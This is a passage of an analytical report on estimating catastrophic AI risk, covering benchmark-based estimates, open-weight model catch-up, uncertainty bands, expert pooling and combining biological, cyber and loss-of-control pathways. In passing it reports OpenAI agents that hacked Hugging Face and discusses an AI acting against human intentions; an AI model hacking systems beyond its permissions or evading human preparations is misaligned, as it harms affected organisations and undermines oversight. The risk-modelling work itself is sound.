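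Murray and colleagues took a scenario in which criminals attack a large company, and studied only one step, whether the group succeeds in creating and using malware. Professional forecasters had put the chance of success without AI at 25%. The benchmark was Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from hacking competitions, whose difficulty can be measured by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. Murray and colleagues picked five tasks, with times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each task, experts estimated the criminals' chance of success if it was the hardest one their AI model could solve. The experts worked in two groups and revised their estimates after a short discussion.

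The experts thought the models of the time would raise the chance of success from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model that could solve the hardest tasks would raise it to 40–65%. If nothing else in the scenario changed, the frequency of successful attacks would rise in proportion, by a factor of 1.2–1.4 with the models of the time and 1.6–2.6 with the stronger model.

The wide range at the top comes mostly from a disagreement between the groups. For the four-hour task, the final estimates in one group were 55%, 60% and 60%, while both remaining experts in the other group gave 33%. The first group reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skill, so a model that could do the task would help them a lot. The second thought that competition tasks are self-contained, whereas real malware involves many connected problems. More benchmark data wouldn't settle the disagreement, because it was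 about how to interpret the scores. Trials that measure how much AI helps people with the real task would be more useful, as Murray and colleagues suggest.

The study was a small pilot. Only seven experts answered every question or stayed to the end, and Murray and colleagues discarded answers from two who had misread the question. Some participants felt pushed to raise their estimates with each task because the tasks came in order of difficulty.

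Such a mapping is attractive because an analyst can reuse it. In SaferAI's six-step method, Murray and colleagues link benchmark scores to the factors in each scenario, so assessing a new model requires only a new score, not another round of expert workshops.

### When a benchmark stops working

Reusing the mapping fails once models reach the top of the scale. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an analysis by the research organization Epoch AI, reports that Mythos Preview essentially saturates Cybench. The mapping would therefore give the same 40–65% for Mythos Preview and every stronger model since. That range is now better read as the estimate the experts would give for the weakest model that can solve every task on the test.

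Saturation also hid a difference between models. Some people argued that Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than GPT-5.5, partly because both scored near the maximum on several tests and because some comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, including newer and harder ones, into an index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

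A lead like this shifts the probabilities in a dated curve to earlier years. If a similar index for biology showed a seven-month lead, the chance of being above the thresholds in 2027 would rise from 20% to about 38%, based on interpolation between the years in the table. The rate would rise from 0.0033 to 0.0049 epidemics a year, or to between 0.0040 and 0.0062 across the 3-to-13-month interval. This calculation treats the lead as a one-time jump. If the lead marked the start of a faster trend, later years would need larger corrections.

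Harder tests can saturate quickly too. AISI's set of short hacking tasks includes only six that take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI then built harder simulated networks for models to attack. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both models solved the hardest network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved it. This jump shows that capability has passed the level needed to solve the network, but not by how much.

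A benchmark can also measure one ability while the risk depends on another. The tests in Epoch AI's index mostly measure how well a model exploits known software flaws. The evidence on finding new flaws was less clear. In May 2026, 21 organizations reported 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline, but Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in credits for the search, so some of the increase may have come from spending. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, which had been heavily audited. An analyst should therefore raise the estimate for exploiting flaws by more than the estimate for finding them.

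### Release, catch-up and late defenses

The experts in the Cybench study assumed that the criminals could use the model freely. In practice, this depends on how the developer releases it. One way to include access is to let a(t) be the share of would-be attackers who can use the capability at time t:

F(N, t) = F(N | no AI help) + a(t) × [F(N | AI help) − F(N | no AI help)].

This share works much like Anterola and colleagues' exposure factor. Using it assumes that attackers with access are typical of all attackers. If the most skilled attackers are also the best at getting around restrictions, the formula understates the risk.

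In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic limited the strongest hacking capabilities to approved users, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026). These limits keep a(t) low only until someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model. After that, users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't recall the copies, so a(t) can't easily fall again.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models trailed the frontier in hacking ability by 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Lee and Barry (2026) reached a similar figure in October in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In November, Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 from June on three new simulated networks, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1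 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). This suggests that the big jump in the spring did not lengthen the gap.

The gap in general ability is often shorter. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) gives an average of four months, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro at 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo at 177. An analyst should use the gap for the specific capability in question where an estimate exists.

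There is less evidence for biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. SaferAI found that the model was only a few months behind leading US models on biological and hacking tasks, and that it refused none of the risky tasks it was given. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than US models.

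Defenses can arrive even later. The table shows the biological rate for the two years after the first model crosses both thresholds. The calculation assumes that safeguards stop nine in ten attackers from using that model, that an open-weight model matches it after six months, and that new defenses halve the rate after 18 months.

| Months | What has changed | Epidemics per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Only models with safeguards have the capability | 0.0024 |
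| 7–18 | An open-weight model has it too | 0.0105 |
| 19–24 | New defenses are in wide use | 0.0053 |

The chance of an epidemic over the two years is 1.4%, and almost three quarters of it falls in the 12 months between the open-weight release and the new defenses. Delaying the release would reduce the expected number of epidemics by about 0.0007 per month, and getting the defenses sooner would reduce it by about 0.0004 per month. These figures depend on the invented inputs, but the same calculation works for any estimate of the three dates.

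A defense can even raise the risk before it lowers it. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) tested what an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, could do with Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. For software, then, the date that matters is when most users have installed a fix, not when the developer writes it.

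Restricting a model's release reduces the risk of loss of control much less than the risk of misuse. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 ran partly on an unreleased model. The dated curve for misuse should rise when attackers get access to a capability, but the curve for loss of control should rise as soon as a developer starts running a model with that capability.

### How long a curve stays valid

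Nuclear engineers call a plant's risk model a "living" risk assessment if they keep it in line with the plant's current design and operating record. A 2007 US rule requires companies with a newer type of reactor license to upgrade their risk models every four years. Many plants also run software called a risk monitor, which recalculates the chance of an accident when, for example, a backup generator is out for repair. A plant's operator usually knows about such changes in advance because its own staff make them, but an AI developer may not learn that a rival has published a dangerous model until everyone else does.

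Four years would be far too long for an AI curve. If the rate doubles every d months and the analyst can accept an error of up to a factor of k, the curve stays valid for d × log₂ k months. If k is two, a curve would last eight months at AISI's November 2025 doubling time and 4.7 months at its February 2026 one. Both figures assume that risk grows as fast as the length of hacking tasks that AI can complete, which nobody has shown. An error of a factor of two is small compared with the uncertainty in the biological rates, but it is worth correcting because the analyst knows its direction.

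A fixed schedule can miss a sudden jump, so certain events should prompt a redraw whenever they happen.

| Event | What to update |
|---|---|
| Tests show that a model has reached a higher capability level | The probability of each level, P(c, t) |
| A benchmark saturates | The benchmark, and the experts' estimates that depend on it |
| A new trial measures how much AI helps people | The conditional curve, F(N \| c) |
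| An open-weight model catches up, or someone steals a model's weights | The share of attackers with access, a(t) |
| Attackers defeat a safeguard, or a new defense comes into wide use | The share with access, or the conditional curve |

The first event can happen without a new product. AISI found that a later version of Mythos Preview could complete a simulated attack that no model had completed before. A developer that redraws its curve only when it launches a model under a new name would miss such a change.

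Most of these events do not change the conditional curves, so those curves stay valid longer than the dated one. They too will eventually need updating, because vaccines, laboratory equipment and the number of trained biologists also change.

### Recurring risks and one-time transitions

Biological misuse is a recurring risk. While the capability and some willing attackers exist, an attack could happen in any year, and a year without one does not lower the risk in later years. At a constant 0.0105 a year, the chance of at least one epidemic from 2027 to the end of 2100 is 54%. The actual chance could be much lower if defenses improve.

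Some of the risk of losing control may instead belong to a single transition, such as the first time that people hand important decisions to AI systems more capable than themselves. If that goes well, this part of the risk is over. Its contribution to a dated curve is

λ(t) = q × P(the transition happens in year t),

where q is the chance that the transition ends in catastrophe. With q at 5%, and a 10% chance that the transition happens in 2027, the contribution for that year is 0.005. A 20% chance in 2028 would add 0.01 for that year. However the dates turn out, the total can't exceed 5%. An analyst who mistook the 2027 figure for a recurring rate and extended it to 2100 would get 31%.

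Keeping AI below the biological thresholds for one more year avoids 0.009 expected epidemics, the difference between the two rates, but delaying the transition by a year only moves the 5% risk to a later date unless people use the time to reduce q.

There may be more than one transition. If each new generation of AI systems is different enough to test control anew, the risk recurs with every generation. Five generations with a 1% risk each would carry a combined risk of 4.9%, about the same as a single transition at 5%, but a sixth would add almost another percentage point. For loss of control, the analyst should therefore report q and the expected dates alongside the annual rate, and state how many transitions the estimate assumes.

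## Showing how uncertain the curve is

The chemical site's toxic cloud had a known frequency of 0.001 a year, so only chance determined when it would happen. With AI, the frequency itself is unknown, even for a fixed date and level of capability. An F-N curve drawn as a single line represents chance, but it doesn't show how sure its author is of the frequencies.

If a hundred sites each have a known accident rate of 0.01 a year, they will average about one accident a year in total. Suppose instead that all hundred share one unknown rate, equally likely to be zero or 0.02. The expected total is still one a year, but the sites will actually average either two a year or none. AI estimates are more like the second case, because one mistaken assumption can affect the whole curve.

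Touzet and colleagues attribute most of the uncertainty about advanced AI to incomplete knowledge. There is little historical data, outside researchers often lack access to the models, and even developers can't predict a model's behavior from a blueprint, because training produces its inner workings. More research could reduce this uncertainty, but it wouldn't let anyone predict the year in which a chance accident will happen.

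### A family of curves

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) distinguishes two ideas that people often call by the same name: frequency, which is the result of repeating something many times, even if only in imagination, and probability, which is a degree of belief. Someone about to toss an unfamiliar coin can give one probability for heads on the next toss, but if asked what share of 10,000 tosses will be heads, they would spread their belief over many possible shares. Kaplan and Garrick call this approach "probability of frequency".

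If an analyst could repeat 2027 millions of times under the same conditions and count the AI-caused events that kill N or more people, the counts would give one exact F-N curve. Since nobody can do this, the analyst considers many possible curves and gives each a probability. At every N, the analyst sorts the curves by height and marks the percentiles. If the 95th percentile at a million deaths is 0.06 a year, the analyst is 95% confident that the true frequency is no higher than that. The space between the 5th and 95th percentiles is a 90% uncertainty band.

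Averaging the heights at each N gives the mean curve, which is the one to use if a single curve is needed. The edges of the band may not match any single plausible curve. For example, if one theory predicts many small attacks and another predicts a few huge ones, the upper edge follows the first theory on the left of the graph and the second on the right.

### The band around the biological curve

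With AI help, Righetti's simulations gave a 90% range from 0.15% to 12.75% for the annual chance of an epidemic. The top is 85 times the bottom. If the distribution is lognormal, the two ends are 3.29 standard deviations apart on a logarithmic scale, so

σ = ln(85) / 3.29 = 1.35,

median = √(0.15% × 12.75%) = 1.4%,

mean = median × e^(σ²/2) = 1.4% × 2.5 = 3.4%.

The fit is imperfect because Righetti's central estimate was 1.05%. A lognormal with that median and the same spread would have a mean of 2.6%.

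Each value in the table is a fitted rate multiplied by the share of epidemics that reach a given death toll. The calculation treats annual probabilities as frequencies, which makes the highest values about 7% too low.

| Deaths, N | 5th percentile | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.4 × 10⁻³ | 1.3 × 10⁻² | 3.3 × 10⁻² | 1.2 × 10⁻¹ |
| 1 million | 7.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.9 × 10⁻³ | 1.7 × 10⁻² | 6.4 × 10⁻² |
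| 10 million | 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.7 × 10⁻³ | 6.4 × 10⁻³ |
| 100 million | 7.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ |

This band is equally wide at every death toll because it reflects uncertainty only in the rate of epidemics. A realistic band would be wider at higher death tolls. Suppose the median death toll of an epidemic, so far fixed at 1 million, could lie anywhere from about 330,000 to 3 million. That hardly affects the share of epidemics that kill at least 100,000 people, but the share that kill at least 10 million could be anywhere from 0.8% to 19%. With both uncertainties combined, the top of the band is still about 85 times the bottom at 100,000 deaths, but roughly 250 times at 10 million and over 1,000 times at 100 million.

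### Mean, median or 95th percentile

Suppose a regulator sets a limit of 0.01 per year, or once a century, on the frequency of epidemics that kill at least a million people. The median in the table is below this limit, while the mean and the 95th percentile are above it. All three come from the same analysis, which gives a 39% chance that the true frequency exceeds the limit. An analyst who publishes one line without saying which it is therefore omits the information that determines whether the risk is judged to be within the limit. Which line the regulator should use depends partly on how cautious it wants to be.

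In this fit, the mean lies at the 75th percentile, so the true rate is probably lower than the mean. The mean also depends heavily on the least certain part of the distribution, since the highest 5% of possible rates contribute 38% of its value.

Greater uncertainty also raises the mean. If the ends of the range differed by a factor of 1,000 instead of 85, with the same median, the mean would be nine times the median instead of 2.5 times. A developer whose model has to pass a test based on the mean therefore benefits from understating the uncertainty. An outside reviewer should check the width of the range as carefully as the median.

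### Whether AI risk is probably below average

Alex Bates argues in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that people overestimate the risk of losing control of AI because they ignore this gap between typical and average values. According to Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, the essay won a third prize, though the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

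Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk to give probabilities for a six-step chain adapted from Carlsmith's, assuming that advanced AI is invented. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% chance of catastrophe. Bates then built 5,000 artificial forecasts by picking a random respondent's answer for each step. About half of these forecasts were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. Their geometric mean, which averages on a logarithmic scale, was 1.6%.

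A smaller example shows why so many forecasts are low. Suppose catastrophe requires two steps, each equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. The four possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their mean is 25%, but three of the four are 9% or less. One low probability is enough to make the product low, because the other probability can't exceed 100%.

The 1.6% figure is calculated correctly but is the wrong one for most decisions. If 5% of the forecasts are 50% or higher, they alone add at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall probability. The ordinary mean of the 5,000 forecasts is just under 10%.

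Decisions should follow the mean. Suppose the risk of a $100 billion disaster is equally likely to be 0.1% or 20%. The mean risk is about 10% and the geometric mean is 1.4%. An insurer that covered a thousand separate risks like this one would pay about 100 claims on average, not 14. A $5 billion safeguard that would prevent the disaster is worth buying, because the expected loss without it is about $10 billion. Someone who used the geometric mean would put the expected loss at $1.4 billion and wrongly decide not to buy it.

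Bates accepts that people can dispute which average to use, and cares more about the full distribution. The example also supports that view, because if research could show which risk was the true one before the safeguard had to be bought, the expected cost would fall from $5 billion to about $2.6 billion. Half the time, the safeguard would be unnecessary. Bates therefore recommends spending much more on finding out whether the risk is high or low.

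The claim that the risk is probably low depends on two further assumptions. The first is that the answers to different steps are unrelated. Bates calls the method "incredibly brittle" when they are not. In the two-step example, if both steps always had the same probability, the product would be either 1% or 81%, and the mean would rise from 25% to 41%. The second is that every step is necessary. If either step alone could cause catastrophe, the four possible risks would be 19%, 91%, 91% and 99%, so most of them would be high. Bates found only Carlsmith's chain to use, so the result partly reflects that chain's structure.

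### Pooling expert judgment

Most of the distributions in an AI curve come from experts, so the band depends on how an analyst questions them and combines their answers. Touzet and colleagues call for structured elicitation with calibration. In structured elicitation, the analyst has to define each quantity exactly and ask every expert for a range as well as a central value. The analyst can then use the Delphi method, as in the ransomware study. Calibration means checking experts against questions with known answers. If someone's 90% ranges contain the true answer only half the time, the analyst should widen the ranges or give that person less weight. But for catastrophes, the test questions have to come from other subjects or smaller events.

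The combined estimate also depends on the formula used to pool the answers. In one exercise on possible precursors of existential risk, three members of the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) gave probabilities of 10%, 2% and 0.8% for unintentional biological or chemical harm. The group's pooled figure was 2.6%, which matches the geometric mean of the odds (the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen). The median of the three answers is 2% and the ordinary mean is 4.3%.

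A geometric mean limits the influence of one very high answer, but one very low answer can pull it down sharply. If two people say 10% and a third says one in a million, the geometric mean is 0.2%. A single answer of exactly zero makes the result zero, so Bates changed answers of 0% and 100% to 1% and 99%.

Analysts can reasonably combine different people's estimates of the same quantity with a geometric mean, because it treats a tenfold overestimate and a tenfold underestimate alike. But they should then keep a distribution around the pooled value and use the ordinary mean of that distribution for decisions. The insurer in the example would lose money if it used a geometric mean for its decisions.

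No formula for combining forecasts works well when a panel splits into camps. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. The median forecast for the probability of extinction from engineered pathogens was 0.01% among superforecasters and 1% among biorisk experts. The geometric mean of these two is 0.1%, which differs from each camp's median by a factor of ten.

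The median can be worse, because the choice of panelists can determine the answer. Suppose six people on a panel say 0.01% and five say 1%. The median is 0.01%, but replacing one of the six with someone who says 1% raises it to 1%. The same replacement would raise the ordinary mean by only about a fifth and the geometric mean by about half.

Pooling can also hide the disagreement. Suppose one camp's 90% range is 0.001–0.1% and the other's is 0.1–10%. Taking the geometric mean of the two lower ends and of the two upper ends gives 0.01–1%. On a log scale, this is no wider than either camp's range, and it is centered on 0.1%, a value that both camps consider unlikely. Giving each camp's whole distribution half the weight instead produces a 90% range of about 0.002–6%. This preserves the disagreement, but the distribution has two peaks, and a single shaded band would hide the gap between them.

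An analyst should draw the camps separately when their ranges barely overlap, when discussion hasn't brought them closer, and when they would lead to different decisions. For a catastrophe from engineered pathogens short of extinction, the tournament's medians were 0.8% and 3%. That gap is small compared with the other uncertainties, so pooling does little harm. For extinction, two curves would represent the disagreement more honestly, each with its camp's main assumptions beside it. Kaplan and Garrick's claim that rational people with the same evidence must arrive at the same family of curves seems too optimistic for AI, given the differences in worldview between the institute's sceptical and concerned forecasters.

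### Intervals and broad classes

A full distribution can imply knowledge that nobody has. Published estimates for loss of control range from about 0.0006% to 3% a year. A lognormal distribution with these values as its 5th and 95th percentiles has a mean of 1.2% a year, while a log-uniform distribution between them has a mean of 0.35%. No evidence favors either shape, but the choice changes the mean by a factor of more than three.

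A probability interval avoids that choice by giving only a lower and an upper value. The risk passes if the whole interval is below a limit and fails if the whole interval is above it. If the limit falls inside the interval, the analyst reports that the evidence isn't enough to decide.

The drawback is that intervals widen quickly when multiplied. Suppose a model has six factors, each known to within a factor of three in either direction. The product of the high values is about 530,000 times the product of the low ones. If the factors are independent and lognormal, and the same limits are their 90% ranges, the 90% range of the product spans a factor of only about 220. The wider interval covers the case where all six errors point the same way, but it may be too wide to guide any decision.

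Order-of-magnitude classes are a simpler alternative. An analyst might say only that a risk's probability is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year. Touzet and colleagues describe a similar approach in the UK's National Risk Register, which plots categories of impact against categories of likelihood. Classes discourage arguments over meaningless decimal places, but they are hard to add up. For example, ten separate risks of 1 in 5,000 would each fall in the class between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, but their total, 1 in 500, would fall in the next class up.

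Kaplan and Garrick would probably reject both alternatives, because they hold that when data are insufficient, "there is nothing else one can do but use probability". Anyone who has to accept or refuse a bet does act as if they had chosen a number inside the interval. But when many people will use a graph, whoever draws it can leave that choice to them. For 2027, a percentile band suits the biological curve, because its inputs have at least some evidence behind them, and a plain interval is better for loss of control.

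### Catastrophes nobody has imagined

None of these bands includes risks that the analyst left out. Critics of a major 1970s study of reactor safety said they worried less about the accidents it listed than about those it had missed. Kaplan and Garrick agree that every list is incomplete, but point out that this is equally true of the alternatives to nuclear power. They propose adding a category called "other" and estimating its frequency as for the rest. The analyst always has one piece of evidence for this estimate, which is that no such accident has happened yet, since it would otherwise be on the list.

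That evidence is much stronger for reactors than for AI. Suppose an analyst's initial belief about the rate of unlisted catastrophes follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.05 a year. After T years without one, Bayes' theorem lowers the expected rate to 1 / (20 + T). The expected rate would fall to 0.0019 a year after 500 reactor-years, but only to 0.042 after four years of modern AI, so the AI estimate would still depend mostly on the initial guess.

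Carpenter and colleagues doubt that a probability means much if nobody can describe the event it belongs to. They propose reducing the unimagined category through a process they call "dark speculation". It divides catastrophes into those that people have observed, those they have imagined, and those that "God alone knows". In each round:

1. An agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, including points where someone could have prevented it.
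2. Insurance underwriters estimate how often such an event would happen and how much damage it would do.
3. The underwriters also update their estimates for events that have really occurred.
4. The agency adds the observed and imagined risks together and publishes the total, the story and the separate estimates.

This is modeled on a US terrorism insurance program that has asked insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical radiological attack in Atlanta. Dark speculation would also require probability estimates.

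Suppose observed incidents happen twice a year and kill five people each, or 10 people a year. The underwriters judge that one imagined catastrophe would happen 0.01 times a year and kill 2,000 people, and another 0.0005 times a year and kill 100,000. These add 20 and 50 expected deaths a year, for a total of 80. An analyst who doesn't speculate systematically might still think of some of the risk from imagined catastrophes, say 30%. That analyst's estimate would be 10 + (0.3 × 70) = 31 deaths a year, which is 49 too low.

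The published estimates also give points on an F-N curve, with F(1,000) at 0.0105 a year and F(10,000) at 0.0005 a year. Both would be zero if estimated from the observed incidents alone.

Inventing disaster scenarios could easily make people overestimate risk. Carpenter and colleagues' main safeguard is to keep the writers and underwriters separate, so that the underwriters can give a vivid but implausible story a frequency close to zero. This works only if the underwriters are less alarmed than the writers. If they aren't, one exaggerated estimate could push the total over a regulator's limit, especially in the early rounds.

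The mathematical model also makes three strong assumptions. The first is that catastrophes arrive independently at a constant rate, although the discovery of a new weakness could set off a series of attacks. The second is that the average loss is finite, which rules out an unlimited power law with an exceedance exponent of 1 or less. The third is that the underwriters' errors average out to zero, which is the hardest to defend because there are no real losses to correct those errors against. If all the underwriters share a blind spot, more rounds will make the estimate look more precise without making it more accurate.

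It is also hard to decide what range of events a story represents. An attack in a particular city on a particular morning has almost no chance of happening exactly as written. Kaplan and Garrick note that a scenario such as a broken pipe is a category covering breaks of many sizes. Underwriters would likewise have to estimate the frequency of a whole category. The categories must not overlap, or underwriters would count the same risk twice when two stories describe similar attacks.

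Even if all this worked, writers would still tend to imagine disasters like those they already know, and the estimate would leave out whatever they missed. A long list of stories could also make people overconfident that little is missing. Malicious people could learn from published stories, and an AI system acting against human intentions might choose something that people had not prepared for. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some speculation private, though this would make it harder to share and check.

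The argument for dark speculation is theoretical and does not include results from trying it on AI. A useful early test would have several teams write stories independently, then count how many stories describe a kind of catastrophe that no other team thought of. If 30 of 100 did, a standard statistical rule would put the chance that the next story would also be new at about 30%. That would measure how much the teams had left to imagine, but not how likely any of it was to happen. Until such exercises have been run, the 2027 graph should carry a note that its bands cover only the listed pathways.

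## Combining the pathways into one risk profile

To find how often AI might cause a disaster of a given size by any route, an analyst has to add the pathways together. If each event belongs to exactly one pathway, the exceedance frequencies add at every death toll:

F_total(N) = ΣF_j(N),

where j stands for biological misuse, cyber misuse or loss of control. Insurers add catastrophe rates in the same way. A sample table by Homer and Li (2017), in *Notes on Using Property Catastrophe Model Results*, lists three possible catastrophes with rates of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5 a year, so the total rate is 0.7 a year.

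The rule holds even if the pathways are correlated, because a frequency is an expected number of events, and expected numbers always add. If a biological disaster and a cyber disaster each happen in one year out of 100, their combined frequency is 0.02 a year, whether they always fall in different years or always in the same year. But the probability that a year has at least one disaster is 2% in the first case and 1% in the second.

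Touzet and colleagues warn against simply adding individual failure probabilities, because the parts of a system affect one another. This warning applies when building each pathway's curve. Once the curves include those effects, analysts can add their frequencies.

### The combined example

The table adds the biological curve with AI help, the invented cyber curve and the illustrative extinction rate of 10⁻⁴ a year.

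| Deaths, N | Biological | Cyber | Extinction | Total per year | Return period | Largest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.05 × 10⁻² | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ | 1.16 × 10⁻² | 86 years | Biological, 91% |
| 100,000 | 1.00 × 10⁻² | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 1.01 × 10⁻² | 99 years | Biological, 99% |
| 1 million | 5.25 × 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴ | 5.35 × 10⁻³ | 190 years | Biological, 98% |
| 100 million | 5.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁴ | 1.05 × 10⁻⁴ | 9,500 years | Extinction, 95% |

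Biological attacks dominate up to about 27 million deaths, and extinction dominates beyond that. Cyberattacks never dominate in this range. If the cyber line continued toward fewer deaths at the same slope, it would cross the biological curve at about 95 deaths, but neither curve is reliable there.

The ranking by expected deaths is different, because extinction still accounts for about 97% of them. Cyberattacks add only about 17 a year.

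All three columns must assume the same scenario. The biological column applies only if AI has crossed both of Righetti's capability thresholds. With the invented 20% chance of that in 2027, the biological rate falls to 0.0033 a year and the total rate at 1,000 deaths falls to 0.0044. The cyber share then rises from 9% to 23%, even though the cyber rate is unchanged.

### Correlation and the uncertainty band

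Correlation doesn't change the average total, but it can make the uncertainty band much wider. Suppose each of three pathways has a 60% chance of a low rate of 0.001 a year and a 40% chance of a high rate of 0.009 a year.

| Total rate per year | Chance if the pathways are unrelated | Chance if all three rates are high or low together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 21.6% | 60% |
| 0.011 | 43.2% | 0% |
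| 0.019 | 28.8% | 0% |
| 0.027 | 6.4% | 40% |

The mean total is 0.0126 whether the pathways' rates are unrelated or rise and fall together, but the highest total is six times as likely when they rise and fall together. Medians and percentiles don't add the way means do. Each pathway's median is 0.001, but the median total is 0.011 if the pathways are unrelated. Adding the 95th percentiles of the separate curves generally gives the 95th percentile of the total only if the rates rise and fall together.

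Some correlation is likely for AI risks. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, most current risk models assume that their inputs are independent, but AI capabilities tend to improve together. An AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Capabilities may also improve together across pathways, since general progress in AI could help with both biology and hacking. Progress could also strengthen defenses, which would offset some of the added risk.

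The dominant pathway at the edge of the band may differ from the one in the central estimate. At a million deaths, the 95th percentile of the biological curve is 0.064 a year, and the highest published estimate for loss of control is about 0.03 a year. If all of the loss-of-control estimate were extinction risk, loss of control would make up about a third of the combined upper figure, compared with 2% in the table.

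### Several disasters in one year

Correlation also affects how often disasters fall in the same year. Insurers account for this with two curves. The occurrence exceedance probability curve gives the chance that the largest single loss in a year exceeds a given amount, and the aggregate exceedance probability curve gives the chance that the year's total loss exceeds it. In another example from Homer and Li, four years of records contain losses of 100 in the first year, none in the second, 500 and 300 in the third, and 100 in the fourth. No single loss exceeds 500, but the annual total does in one year out of four. The two curves are identical if there is never more than one loss in a year.

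Natural disasters can cluster too. Latchman and Higgs (2013) explain in *An investigation into aggregate vs. occurrence losses for European extra-tropical cyclones* that several storms tend to hit Europe in the same winter, so insurers' losses for the season can be well above the loss from the worst storm.

A stolen AI model could have a similar effect. Suppose criminals steal a dangerous model in one year out of 20. In that year there is a 20% chance of a biological attack and, separately, a 20% chance of a cyberattack. In other years there are no attacks. Each attack kills 6,000 people. The table compares this with two unrelated kinds of attack that each have a 1% chance every year.

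| | Unrelated attacks | Attacks that depend on the theft |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of attacks per year | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Chance that at least one attack kills 6,000 people | 1.99% | 1.8% |
| Chance that the year's attacks kill at least 10,000 people in total | 0.01% | 0.2% |

The F-N curve is the same in both columns, but a year with both attacks is 20 times as likely if they depend on the theft. This difference matters when deciding how many hospital beds or emergency crews to keep ready. If a developer published the model's weights instead, the danger would continue beyond that year.

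In the combined example, if all disasters were independent, two or more that each killed at least 1,000 people would occur in the same year only about once in 15,000 years. The single-event and annual-total curves would then be almost identical. An analyst who thinks a shared cause is plausible should publish both curves.

### Copulas and Bayesian networks

A copula is a mathematical function that links several probability distributions without changing any of them. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) describes how to use one in a simulation. The computer draws a set of correlated percentiles, such as the 90th for one risk and the 85th for another. It looks up the loss at each percentile, adds the losses and repeats the process many times to produce a distribution of total losses.

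The paper uses a Gaussian copula, which is based on the bell curve and needs only a correlation for each pair of risks. Unless two risks are perfectly correlated, the copula treats their outcomes as closer to independent the more extreme they are. It could therefore understate the chance that a stolen model leads to two very large disasters in one year.

A Bayesian network represents the causes directly, using a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and a table of probabilities for each effect. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* represents each of its nine scenarios this way. The theft example is also a small Bayesian network, with arrows from the theft to each kind of attack. An analyst can use the network to update estimates after an attack. In the example, a cyberattack would prove that a theft had happened, so the analyst would raise the chance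 of a biological attack that year from 1% to 20%.

Large networks are hard to fill in because an effect with ten yes-or-no causes can need 1,024 probabilities. Standard networks also can't directly represent feedback loops, such as attackers and defenders responding to one another. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes that modeling dependence can add inputs so uncertain that they defeat the purpose of modeling it. A small network with one or two shared causes, such as theft or the release of open weights, is the better choice for the 2027 curve because readers can understand and dispute each probability.

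### Ways to get the total wrong

The same event can belong to two pathways. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes a sudden loss of control in which an AI system makes biological weapons and causes human extinction, which could easily be counted as a biological disaster too. If 30% of the worked example's extinction rate involved pathogens and the biological curve also included those cases, the total at 100 million deaths would rise from 1.05 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.35 × 10⁻⁴ a year. A workable rule is to classify events by who chose to cause the harm, not by the weapon. The worked example avoids this overlap because Righetti counts only human attackers.

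Broad forecasts overlap with the individual pathways in a less obvious way. The 2026 expert panel's forecasts, for example, cover every kind of AI catastrophe, so an analyst can compare them with the combined curve but shouldn't add them as another pathway.

Adding separate curves can also leave deaths out. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience* defines a compound risk as two or more events that coincide and do more harm together than they would separately. Suppose an epidemic alone would kill a million people and a cyberattack on hospitals alone would kill 2,000, but together they would kill 1.5 million. Counting them separately misses 498,000 deaths. Giving the combination its own row and subtracting its frequency from the other two corrects this. If each event happens 0.01 times a year and the two coincide 0.002 times a year, the three rows would have frequencies of 0.008,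 0.008 and 0.002. UKHSA, Britain's health security agency, gives combined events a separate theme in its first assessment of health risks.

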